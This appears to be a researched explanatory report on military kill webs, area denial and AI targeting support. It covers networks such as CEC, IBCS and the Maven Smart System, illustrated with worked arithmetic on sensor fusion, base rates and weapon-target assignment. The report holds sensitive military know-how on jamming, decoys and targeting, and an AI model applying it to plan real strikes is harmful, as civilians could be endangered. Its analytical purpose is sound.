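# Kill webs and area denial: networked targeting, AI decision support and deterrence

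## Kill chains, kill webs and area denial

A kill web is a military network in which many sensors can pass targets to many weapons, so that an attack does not depend on any single drone, headquarters or gun. Software merges the sensor reports, ranks the targets and recommends a weapon for each. One purpose is area denial, which means making an area too dangerous for an opponent to move or operate in, without necessarily occupying it. NATO commanders plan a network of this kind along the alliance's eastern flank. Supporters expect kill webs to discourage attacks. Critics doubt that people will have enough time to judge the software's recommendations, and some fear that a crisis between two sides with such networks would be harder to contain.

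A column of thirty armoured vehicles is driving towards a river crossing at night. In a kill chain, one brigade's drone detects the column. The drone's operator radios brigade headquarters, where an analyst studies the video and identifies the vehicles as hostile. An officer decides to attack and calls the brigade's own artillery battery, whose crew works out the firing data and shoots. The drone then flies back over the road to count the wrecks. If a jammer cuts the drone's radio, or the battery is moving, the column drives on, even though a rocket launcher from the neighbouring division is idle within range.

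In a kill web, the brigade's drone, a radar aircraft a hundred kilometres away and a satellite all detect the same column and report it to a common network. Software matches the three reports to the same vehicles, keeps one running estimate of where they are and lists the weapons that could reach them, with the neighbouring division's launcher at the top. An officer approves the strike. The launcher's crew fires on the drone's coordinates without ever having spoken to its operator, and the radar aircraft checks the result. If the drone goes silent, the network still has the radar report, and if the launcher is out of action, the next weapon on the list fires instead.

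Part of the advantage comes from the number of possible paths from detection to attack. One sensor, one command post and one weapon make one path. Four sensors, three command posts and five weapons that can all work with one another make sixty (4 × 3 × 5), and twenty-four remain after the loss of one of each (3 × 2 × 4). The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023), from a US air-power think tank, similarly argues that more compatible units create more paths, which helps a force survive losses, attack more targets at once and be less predictable.

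The sixty paths depend on the twelve units being compatible. If all the units rely on one satellite relay, or half of them cannot read the others' data format, the paths do not exist in practice. *Preparing for the High End Fight* (Laird and Timperlake, 2018) reports that Rear Admiral Manazir, then in charge of warfare systems on the US Navy's staff, saw this problem and wanted a fleet that could keep fighting after an enemy had cut its network.

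### The six steps

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare's 'Kill Web'* lists the steps of an attack in the usual American order: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For the column on the road, finding means noticing that something is moving there. Fixing means establishing exactly where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Tracking is necessary because the coordinates of a moving vehicle soon go out of date. Targeting means choosing a weapon, checking that the attack is lawful and within orders, and getting approval. After the engagement, assessing means taking a second look at the road and deciding whether to shoot again. A kill web keeps these six steps but lets any of several connected units carry out each one.

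A sensor is any device that collects data on what is happening, such as a radar, camera, microphone or satellite. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back, from passive ones, which only receive. An active radar can give away its own position. The paper also counts telling enemy forces from friendly ones and from civilians among a sensor's most important jobs. An effector is whatever acts on the target, which can be a jammer as well as a missile, gun or drone. The track, which connects the two, is the running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Data fusion uses statistical methods to combine reports from several sensors into one track or one picture.

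### A person still approves the attack

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one.

The US Army's Project Convergence exercise of 2021 shows how little can separate a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon. *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* (Eshel) describes four linked programs used in the exercise. RAINMAKER translated data from different sensors into a common form, and PROMETHEUS searched the data for targets. FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons and gave the commander dozens of possible pairings. Once the commander had chosen, SHOT passed the order to the weapon. If FIRESTORM were connected directly to SHOT, without the commander's choice, the same equipment would be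 an autonomous weapon. The distinction therefore depends on that choice, and on whether the commander has the time and information to refuse.

Until at least the early 2010s, the American military left the decision to attack to humans. In *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, Watts (2013) gives the example of the Reaper drone, whose operators in Nevada could attack a target in Pakistan almost immediately over a satellite link, but a human still decided whether to attack.

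The person can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even where it is reliable. For example, an officer who once saw the software label a tractor as a tank might ignore its later correct identifications.

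### Area denial and deterrence

The standard definitions come from *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, by Krepinevich, Watts and Work (2003) of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank. "Anti-access" means keeping US forces out of a whole theatre of war, for instance by firing missiles at the ports and airfields through which they would arrive. "Area denial" is narrower and means preventing them from acting freely inside the zone that the enemy directly controls. On land, the enemy can do this with minefields and with rocket fire on troops who have just landed and not yet spread out. In the air it can combine fighters with air defences, and at sea it can use anti-ship missiles, submarines, mines and small attack craft. The general definition given at the start is the same, except that it doesn't assume the defender already controls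 the zone.

Area denial does not strictly require a kill web. A minefield denies an area without a network, but an attacker who finds it can clear a lane or drive around it. A network that can track an attacking column and direct weapons at it from several directions also covers the detour, as long as the network works.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. For example, an attacker may see that a river crossing is in range of enemy launchers and conclude that its column would not get across. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the attack, perhaps far from the battlefield. It can work even if the attack would succeed, provided the attacker believes the threat. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It weakens when each side has weapons that are dangerous to the other but easy to destroy, because the side that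 waits may lose its weapons.

### From Assault Breaker to joint all-domain command and control

Soviet officers developed much of the early theory, with American technology in mind. By the early 1980s they were writing about the "reconnaissance-strike complex". Watts explains that it combined precision munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command and control fast enough to respond almost at once. Grau and Bartles, in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, add that the strike complex used missiles and aircraft to strike deep behind the front, while a "reconnaissance-fire complex" did the same job at the tactical level.

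The American programme that worried them was Assault Breaker, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 1978. NATO expected a Soviet invasion to come in waves, and the programme aimed to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar called Pave Mover would detect the moving tanks, and missiles would carry guided submunitions to them. Robert Tomes, in War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, dates the successful demonstration to late 1981; Watts says only that tests had shown the idea to be feasible by December 1982. Tomes also puts the target tanks ninety miles (about 145 kilometres) away, but Watts gives the two test missiles ranges of 100 and 120 kilometres, so either one figure is wrong or they measure different things. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* lists the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army Tactical Missile System among the results,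 and US forces used the two together in the 1991 Gulf War.

Assault Breaker added a loop of sensor, computer and missile that could catch moving vehicles within minutes. It was more a fast chain than a web, but the Soviet reaction raised both of the worries people now have about kill webs, that they rush decisions and encourage striking first. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter in a 1987 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, collects the evidence (FOFA, or Follow-On Forces Attack, was NATO's plan for hitting the later waves of a Soviet attack). Major General Vorob'yev estimated in 1985 that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target. In the Second World War, he wrote, a regiment or battalion often had three or four days to prepare an offensive. Soviet writers expected decisions to get worse as the time shrank, and looked to more automation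 and more initiative from junior officers. Vorob'yev also called for pre-emptive fire on the new weapons, and crisis stability requires that neither side have an incentive to do this. The Soviet press was at the same time running a campaign against FOFA that aimed to split NATO, so the discussion of tactics is better evidence of real concern than the public warnings about world peace.

The debate about anti-access and area denial, which Krepinevich and two colleagues did much to shape in 2003, reversed the roles, with American forces now the target. Future opponents had seen coalition forces assemble undisturbed before defeating Iraq, and would try to prevent a repeat. With commercial satellite services and a moderate number of missiles, even a regional power could threaten large fixed bases. The debate also introduced geography and the idea that the threat alone might deter an army from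 intervening. The three analysts dismissed the objection that the danger was overblown as a gamble. The danger arrived more slowly than many had expected. Ten years later Watts, one of the three, wrote that long-range precision strike was still virtually an American monopoly and that China was the most likely to begin catching up.

In the late 2010s DARPA proposed mosaic warfare, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare* presents as a response to China in particular. An F-35 fighter carries its own radar, computers and missiles, whereas a mosaic force would spread those functions across many simpler craft and combine them for each task. Breaking Defense (2019) reported a talk in which DARPA's Timothy Grayson said the commander would build a plan from whatever was available at that moment. In DARPA's *Mosaic Warfare*, Grayson's predecessor, Burns, says this approach makes it possible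 to mass firepower "without having to mass your forces."

DARPA did not claim to have this yet. *Distributed Kill Chains* (O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, 2021), a RAND Corporation study, reproduces the agency's own four-stage scheme, in which the last two stages had no example.

| Stage | How the parts come together | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed kill chain | Engineers connect existing systems by hand | NIFC-CA, a US Navy project | Fixed, slow to build, hard to enlarge |
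| System of systems | Engineers prepare systems for several combinations | SoSITE, a DARPA programme | Cannot take in new capabilities on the fly |
| Adaptive kill web | Partly automated selection of a ready-made web before the mission | None yet | A fixed playbook with few kill chains |
| Mosaic warfare | New webs composed during the campaign | None yet | Human decision-makers limit the scale |

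The person who approves each attack is a safeguard but also the bottleneck in DARPA's scheme. The Mitchell Institute's *Scale Scope Speed Survivability* (2023) would have air battle managers near the front assemble kill chains, which would move the bottleneck forward but not remove it.

Joint all-domain command and control, or JADC2, extended the ambition to every branch of the US armed forces. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed its implementation strategy in May 2021. By then, according to CSIS, the Air Force, Army and Navy each had its own networking programme, and nobody was in charge of the whole effort. The Air Force's two newest fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could not communicate directly with each other, and one workaround was a U-2 spy plane carrying radio equipment to translate between them.

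### A shared picture or a shared shot

"Kill web" is the name of a working design and also a slogan. Laird and Timperlake use it to describe task forces' ability to deliver "force dominance in an area of interest", which engineers could not test. Laird (2026), in *From Kill Chain to Kill Web*, applies the term to air and missile defence as a whole. Niewood and Grant (2020) wrote bluntly in *Battle Networks*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, that "talking about kill chains isn't the same as building them", and CSIS complained in 2021 that generic language obscured the debate over JADC2.

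One question separates the design from the slogan. Can a weapon fire on another unit's data, or do the units only share a display?

On a shared display, every headquarters sees a symbol for the column on its map. The symbol can be a minute old and a few hundred metres off and still help a commander decide where to send a battalion. A missile needs much more: a position accurate enough to hit, the target's speed and direction, the time of the measurement, and often fresh updates during the flight. The two jobs call for different networks. An analysis of land forces' communications that The Republic of Agora (2023) carried treats a single architecture for everything as a mistake. It proposes one network for awareness among neighbouring units, which can manage with low bandwidth and some delay, and another for fire control, with high bandwidth and very little delay. It gives the name "kill web"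 only to the second. (Orders and reports from headquarters get a third.)

The Navy's NIFC-CA (Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air) passes the test. A ship's radar cannot detect a cruise missile flying low beyond the horizon, but an aircraft overhead can. In one trial that O'Donoughue and colleagues describe, an F-35 detected the threat and sent targeting data to a ground station, which used the data to launch an interceptor and guide it to the target.

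Yet NIFC-CA is at the lowest stage of DARPA's scheme, because its engineers defined and tested each kill chain in advance and it cannot form new ones as needed. Even this minimum, firing on another unit's data, was hard to reach. The project began in 1996, but the Navy did not declare initial operational capability for its E-2D radar aircraft until 2014. O'Donoughue and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the work of connecting older systems that were not designed to work together.

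## How a sensor reading becomes a recommended shot

Two American air-defence networks already let one unit fire on another unit's data. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) connects the radars of ships and aircraft, and the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and missile launchers on land. Published descriptions of both explain many of the steps between a radar echo and a recommended shot. The rest of this section uses the example of the armoured column on its way to the river crossing. Its lead vehicle is driving at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The numbers in the example are fictitious.

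### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that comes back after 67 microseconds has bounced off something 10 kilometres away. The antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the Doppler shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. Hills, rain and birds also return echoes, so the software ignores anything below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the radar detects more vehicles but also produces more false alarms.

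How much the radar can pass on depends on the link. Hew (2017), in *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, a study for Australia's defence research agency, points out that even a slow link can carry an order in time to be useful, because a correction such as "drop 200" takes only a few bits. Dots on a map take more, since each needs a latitude, longitude and altitude that must be refreshed. Video takes the most, because every pixel needs a value. At 32 bits per number, one position takes 96 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour picture of a million pixels takes 24 million bits. A unit with a weak link may therefore get the vehicle's position without a picture showing what kind of vehicle it is.

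CEC sends the radars' individual measurements rather than finished tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes how each ship receives range, bearing and elevation readings from the others and combines them on board. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) explains that all the ships run the same algorithms on the same data, so their pictures are nearly identical. Combining the readings requires accurate timing. A one-second clock error misplaces the vehicle on the road by 15 metres, but it misplaces an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second by 250 metres. Each CEC unit carries a caesium clock, and the network keeps these clocks within microseconds of one another.

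The software must then work out which readings belong to which vehicle. Suppose the network predicts that the lead vehicle is 10.15 kilometres from the crossing and the next one 10.50 kilometres, each with an error of 60 metres. A new reading puts a vehicle at 10.20 kilometres, with an error of 50 metres. The combined error is 78 metres (√(60² + 50²)). The reading is 50 metres from the lead vehicle's predicted position, or 0.6 times the combined error, and 300 metres from the other's, or 3.8 times, so the software assigns it to the lead vehicle. If the two vehicles close up to 50 metres apart, a reading fits both tracks about equally well and the software may swap them. If it does, any label an analyst attached to one vehicle ends up on the other.

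### Combining the reports

Data fusion pays off when two radars measure the same vehicle. An older radar puts it 10.0 kilometres from the crossing, with an error of 100 metres. A newer one puts it at 10.2 kilometres, with an error of 50 metres. "Error" here means the standard deviation, the typical size of the random scatter in a radar's readings. A plain average would ignore the fact that the newer radar is more precise. The usual method weights each reading by its inverse variance, which is one divided by the square of the error. Since the newer radar's error is half as large, its reading counts four times as much:

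fused distance = (1 × 10.0 + 4 × 10.2) / 5 = 10.16 km

fused error = 1 / √(1/100² + 1/50²) ≈ 45 m

The result is slightly more precise than the better radar alone. CEC also weights each reading by the accuracy of the sensor.

CEC keeps the estimate current with a Kalman filter, a standard method that alternates between prediction and correction. Ten seconds later the vehicle should be 150 metres closer, at 10.01 kilometres. The filter gives this prediction a larger error than before, say 100 metres, because the driver may have braked or turned off. When the newer radar takes another reading, the filter combines it with the prediction at four to one, the same ratio it used for the two radars. If no reading arrives, the filter relies on the prediction alone, which becomes less and less certain. In CEC, another ship's radar can often fill the gap.

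The stated error of 45 metres is right only if the radars' errors are random and independent. Suppose the vehicle is really at 10.0 kilometres, and the newer radar's antenna points just over one degree away from where its software assumes. From ten kilometres away, this can shift the vehicle's measured position about 200 metres along the road. The fused answer is still 10.16 kilometres with a stated error of 45 metres, but it is 160 metres off. After a hundred readings of a parked vehicle from each radar, the stated error falls to 4.5 metres but the answer is still 160 metres off, because averaging reduces random scatter but not a constant offset.

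CEC's engineers deal with this through "gridlock", in which each unit compares its own readings with other units' readings of the same objects and corrects for the misalignment. A single pair of readings 200 metres apart is weak evidence of misalignment, since random errors of 100 and 50 metres would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. A hundred pairs with the same gap are strong evidence, but they don't show which radar is wrong. To find out, the crews need an object whose position they already know. Misalignment can contribute to a mistaken shot, as it did in 2020, when an Iranian crew with a misaligned radar shot down an airliner near Tehran.

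If the alignment, timing and update rate are all good enough, a ship can fire at a target that its own radar never detects. Another ship's radar supplies the data that guide the missile in flight, and the firing ship uses the same data to aim the beam that lights up the target for the missile's final approach.

IBCS does something similar on land. In July 2021 the Army tested it in New Mexico against two stand-ins for cruise missiles. One jammed the radars while the other simulated the attacker. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Flight Test* (2021) lists three Army radars, a Marine Corps radar and two Air Force F-35s as the sensors on the network. Soldiers tracked both targets, identified the attacker and destroyed it with a Patriot interceptor. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* instead reports that the Army intercepted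 both targets, and that the test connected IBCS to the Navy's CEC network. In a 2019 demonstration, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Teams Up With PAC-3 For Cruise Missile Kill*, F-35 data alone was enough to shoot down two cruise missile targets at once. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, reports that in October 2025 soldiers hit two manoeuvring missiles with the first interceptor fired at each.

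The tests show that the method works, but not how reliably. The Army counted the 2021 test as the eighth success out of eight, but a system that worked only 70% of the time would still have about a one-in-seventeen chance of eight straight successes. Tests against one or two targets at a time also reveal little about a mass attack, so testers depend on simulations. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent testing office, says problems with the simulation tools had delayed the office's verdict on IBCS's effectiveness until at least early 2026. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* had already recommended that the Army finish correcting the deficiencies found in the first operational test, whose results remain secret.

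CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* found too little data to judge its newer versions on three types of ship. In a December 2023 test, equipment on a supporting unit failed, and the testers could not answer one of their main questions, how well CEC distributes data. The Navy now expects to finish testing these versions in fiscal year 2028.

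### Deciding what the object is

A track can give an object's position to within a metre without showing whether the object is a military target or a tractor. CEC sorts aircraft using rules about their speed, their position relative to borders and airways, and their replies to a coded radio challenge known as "identification friend or foe". One control unit sets the rules and the other units apply them. Software that identifies vehicles in camera images usually learns from labelled pictures. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) describes a US Army programme, Project Linchpin, that trains models to detect objects and alert analysts to possible targets.

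How far an officer can trust such an alert depends on how common real targets are. Suppose cameras pick up 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects. It produces 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so one flag in three is wrong even though it finds 90% of the real targets. The table below uses the same detector throughout and varies only the number of real targets.

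| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

A detector that did well in an exercise full of tanks can produce mostly false alarms on a road full of farm traffic. The detection rate also changes with terrain and weather, as shown by published figures for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the US military and NATO.

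A second sensor can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a detector with the same success rates but independent errors checks the 135 flags from the middle row. It keeps 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 2 of the 45 false ones, so 97% of the remaining flags are correct. But the network now misses 19 of the 100 real targets, up from 10. And if both detectors mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank, the second check doesn't remove that error.

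Networking also spreads false alarms. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* warns that a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a whole network. If twenty ships each generate two false tracks an hour, every ship has forty to deal with. CEC uses extra processing to filter them out.

Software can also classify people. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that monitors civilian harm, imagines a system that scores a town's residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. A man scores seven, enough to be classed as a member, partly because of his social-media contacts, six phone calls to enemy soldiers and three trips near a base. A soldier's civilian brother might have the same record. The story is a critic's illustration and can't show how often such mistakes happen, but the arithmetic supports its concern.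 If ten residents in a thousand are fighters, the detector in the table would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

Machines took over tracking much earlier than identification. During the Vietnam War, Johns Hopkins engineers measured how well sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin could follow targets on radar screens. The sailors could handle only a limited number at once, and the laboratory developed automatic trackers in the 1970s. But in 2005 Bath and colleagues wrote that people still made most identification decisions in the US military, with automated systems supplying one input. They also cited a Pentagon advisory board that had reviewed the 2003 Iraq campaign and wanted more human involvement in these decisions. A person can use information that doesn't fit into a database. If a car disappears among buildings, an operator who has heard about a roadblock over the radio can guess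 which street the driver will take, but conventional tracking software has no way to use the radio message.

### Choosing a weapon

The network must then rank its list of probable targets. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues) divides the kill chain into 28 functions, which include judging how urgent a threat is, estimating the time available and checking the rules of engagement. One simple ranking method multiplies each target's military value by the probability that it has been identified correctly. A bridging vehicle worth 10 points and identified with 60% certainty scores 6, so it ranks above a tank worth 5 points and identified with 90% certainty, which scores 4.5. An officer sets the point values, and the software applies them to every vehicle on the list.

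Matching weapons to targets is a classic puzzle in operations research, the weapon-target assignment problem:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the value of target i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j destroys it. The variable to choose is xᵢⱼ, which equals 1 if weapon j attacks target i and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can attack at most one target. The goal is to minimize the sum, over all targets, of each target's value multiplied by the chance that it survives everything fired at it.

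Suppose a bridging vehicle is worth 10 points and an air-defence vehicle 8. A rocket launcher has an 80% chance of destroying the bridging vehicle and a 70% chance against the air-defence vehicle. An attack drone has a 70% chance against the bridging vehicle but only 20% against the air-defence vehicle, which can shoot it down. If both weapons attack, there are four possible plans:

| Launcher attacks | Drone attacks | Expected value that survives |
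|---|---|---|
| Bridging vehicle | Air-defence vehicle | 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4 |
| Air-defence vehicle | Bridging vehicle | 10 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.3 = 5.4 |
| Bridging vehicle | Bridging vehicle | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 8 = 8.6 |
| Air-defence vehicle | Air-defence vehicle | 10 + 8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 11.9 |

The best plan leaves 5.4 points. It assigns the launcher to the air-defence vehicle, which no other weapon can deal with, even though the launcher is more effective against the bridging vehicle. Choosing the best single pairing first (launcher against bridging vehicle) and then assigning the drone leaves 8.4 points.

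A person can check every plan when there are only two weapons. Twenty weapons and twenty targets allow 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years. Exact methods can rule out most plans without checking them, but the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem quickly. Military software can instead look for a good plan that may not be the best. A common approach starts with the obvious pairings and then swaps targets between weapons as long as the total falls. In the example above, one swap produces the best plan. In larger cases the search can stop at a plan that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists.

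A near-perfect plan is often unnecessary, because the values and probabilities are rough estimates. Bad inputs do more damage than a slightly imperfect plan. If the "air-defence vehicle" is actually a fuel tanker supplying a hospital, the plan in the second row is still optimal according to the formula. The formula also accounts for civilians only if someone adds a penalty for harming them or forbids certain pairings.

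Faster communications can also increase the number of weapons available. Hew observes that forces hunting moving targets usually connect a sensor to a weapon "just in case", so the weapon may sit idle on standby. With faster links, they could wait and connect a launcher to whichever sensor found a target first.

### What the officer sees

The officer's screen may show all this only as a symbol on a map, a label, a confidence figure and a recommended weapon. The lead vehicle needs a little over eleven minutes to cover its 10.16 kilometres. If the network needs one minute for its calculations and the launcher needs two to prepare and hit the vehicle, the officer has about eight minutes to decide. That is plenty for one vehicle, but for a column of thirty it leaves 16 seconds each. Johnson and colleagues note that higher-stakes functions often need a person, and 16 seconds is least adequate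 for those functions.

CEC's designers made firing with another ship's data look almost the same to operators as firing with their own ship's data. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* presents this as an advantage and reports that the automation reduced operators' workload in fleet evaluations. But an operator who doesn't notice where the data came from has no reason to question the other ship's alignment. Operators can check which sensors contribute to a track on one of the system's displays, if they have time.

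Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let an officer query the network in plain language. The officer can ask which launchers could reach the crossing within ten minutes, or have the model condense two hundred reports into a paragraph or draft three plans. A model can also turn the radio message about a roadblock into data that tracking software can use.

A language model makes different errors from a radar. It can invent a detail, mistranslate a phrase or drop the word "unconfirmed" from a summary. In the story that Airwars tells, an automatic translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon" and sets off an emergency procedure. The translator is unavailable, and the analyst, who doesn't speak the dialect, has three minutes to review all the evidence. When a model drafts plans, it can also leave out the best one, and an officer busy comparing three others may not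 notice. Engineers can measure a radar's scatter and state its error in metres, but a model's sentence comes with no such figure and can sound equally certain whether it is true or false. Linking each sentence to the original report helps if someone opens the links.

After the strike, the drone observes the target again. Suppose the strike had a 70% chance of destroying the vehicle. The assessment software correctly identifies 90% of wrecks but also classifies 20% of surviving vehicles as wrecks. About 9% of the vehicles it reports destroyed will still be working, and the network will stop searching for them. Misidentification is harder to catch at this stage, because a burnt-out tractor also looks destroyed. Unless someone checks what the vehicle was, the network records a success. In Graham, an Army official describes the feedback loop that the service wants for retraining its models. If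 the tractor enters that loop labelled as a tank, the next version of the detector will be trained on the error.

### Spare links and shared mistakes

Suppose each of the six steps, from finding to assessing, works 90% of the time. The whole sequence then succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If every step has two independent options, a step fails only when both options fail, which happens 1% of the time, and the whole sequence succeeds 94% of the time (0.99⁶). This gain in reliability, which requires no better sensors or weapons, is the strongest engineering argument for a kill web.

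The calculation assumes the options fail independently. If all of them rely on a satellite relay that works 90% of the time, the total drops to 85% (0.9 × 0.94), and adding drones or launchers cannot raise it above 90%.

A false record is worse than a broken relay. Suppose a database lists a building as an enemy headquarters, but the soldiers left years ago and a clinic moved in. Every sensor operator, planner and launcher crew on the network works from the same entry. Their equipment works and nobody questions the entry, so the extra links raise the chance of completing an attack on the clinic from 53% to 94%. An outdated record of this kind figures in accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Only information from outside the shared database, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street, can reveal the error.

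Sharing can also make one report look like several. Suppose a drone team reports a vehicle's position with an error of 100 metres, and two headquarters pass the report on separately. If software treats the copies as independent readings and combines them, it will calculate an error of 71 metres (100/√2), even though the second copy adds no information. Similarly, three messages identifying a vehicle as a tank may all come from one analyst. If every report keeps a record of its original source, the software can recognise copies and count them once.

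### Jamming, decoys and lost links

A jammer drowns a radar's echo in noise. Distance favours the jammer, because the radar's signal has to travel to the target and back, while the jammer's travels only one way. If a vehicle carrying its own jammer is twice as far away, the echo is sixteen times weaker but the jamming is only four times weaker. The radar can therefore still detect the vehicle once it gets close enough, but this leaves less time to respond. If jamming cuts the range at which a radar detects an aircraft from 40 kilometres to 20, an aircraft flying towards the radar at 250 metres a second reaches it 80 seconds after detection instead of 160, and every later step, including human approval, has to fit into that time.

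Radio links are vulnerable too. CEC transmits in narrow beams and spreads the signal over a wide band of frequencies, which makes jamming harder. If two units lose contact, the others adjust their schedules in the same way and send the data around the gap. This works only if another route exists and is fast enough. After two minutes without an update, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres of its last known position, far too large an area to aim a missile at.

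Deception is harder to notice than jamming because it produces clean-looking data. A device on a vehicle can record a radar pulse and send it back a microsecond late, which makes the radar place the vehicle 150 metres too far away. Decoys worsen the base-rate problem. If a hundred inflatable tanks are added to the earlier 1,000 objects and the detector flags sixty of them, the network now has 90 correct flags and 105 false ones. Unless someone removes the false flags, they use up missiles and the officer's time. Using different kinds of sensor helps, since an inflatable tank with no warm engine may fool a camera but not a heat sensor. Fusion software that expects only random errors can make matters worse by blending the false signal into the track.

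Lost links also put pressure on commanders to give up control over the decision to fire. If the launcher's crew loses contact with the officer who approves attacks, it can hold fire, decide for itself or, where the equipment allows, let the software attack under rules set in advance. If the crew holds fire, the column reaches the crossing and the enemy benefits from jamming. A crew that decides alone may not have the video, the reports of nearby civilians or the news that friendly troops have moved up. Laird, who promotes the kill-web concept, wants allies to delegate authority before the first shot so that their forces can respond as fast as the network allows. But people who write rules in advance can't know that a refugee convoy will join the road ten minutes before an attack.

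The commander may still have a weak voice link, which Hew points out is enough to give an order. "Fire" takes only a few bits, but the pictures needed to judge the target take millions. Under jamming, a human can therefore keep approving every attack long after the evidence has stopped arriving.

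## What exercises and test figures show about speed and accuracy

The US military now handles many of the steps from sensor report to strike in one program, the Maven Smart System. It began in April 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort drone video with software. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports, citing Palantir's own demonstrations, that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals.

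Yellow boxes on the user's screen mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that are off limits. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a launcher or aircraft, and a munition, for each target. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and can now identify a target and select the force to attack it by clicking on one screen (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In late 2024 the system gained a language model from the AI company Anthropic, which let officers request lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others instead.

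Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the counts probably use different definitions. A March memo ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget, by the end of September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

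Many of these users may never choose a target. The Marines also use Maven to file routine situation reports, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics and budgeting among its newer uses. The growth shows that the software is popular, but it is little evidence of how accurately Maven distinguishes tanks from tractors.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting cell that needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco writes that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match "the performance" of the 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

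The paper doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets hit. The sentence also has no endnote. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven, and attended a development exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the Army and its contractors had built the system, so they had no particular reason to audit its results. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date the achievement to 2022 and credit the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They also word the claim more strongly, saying that 20 people "accomplished targeting work" that had once required 2,000.

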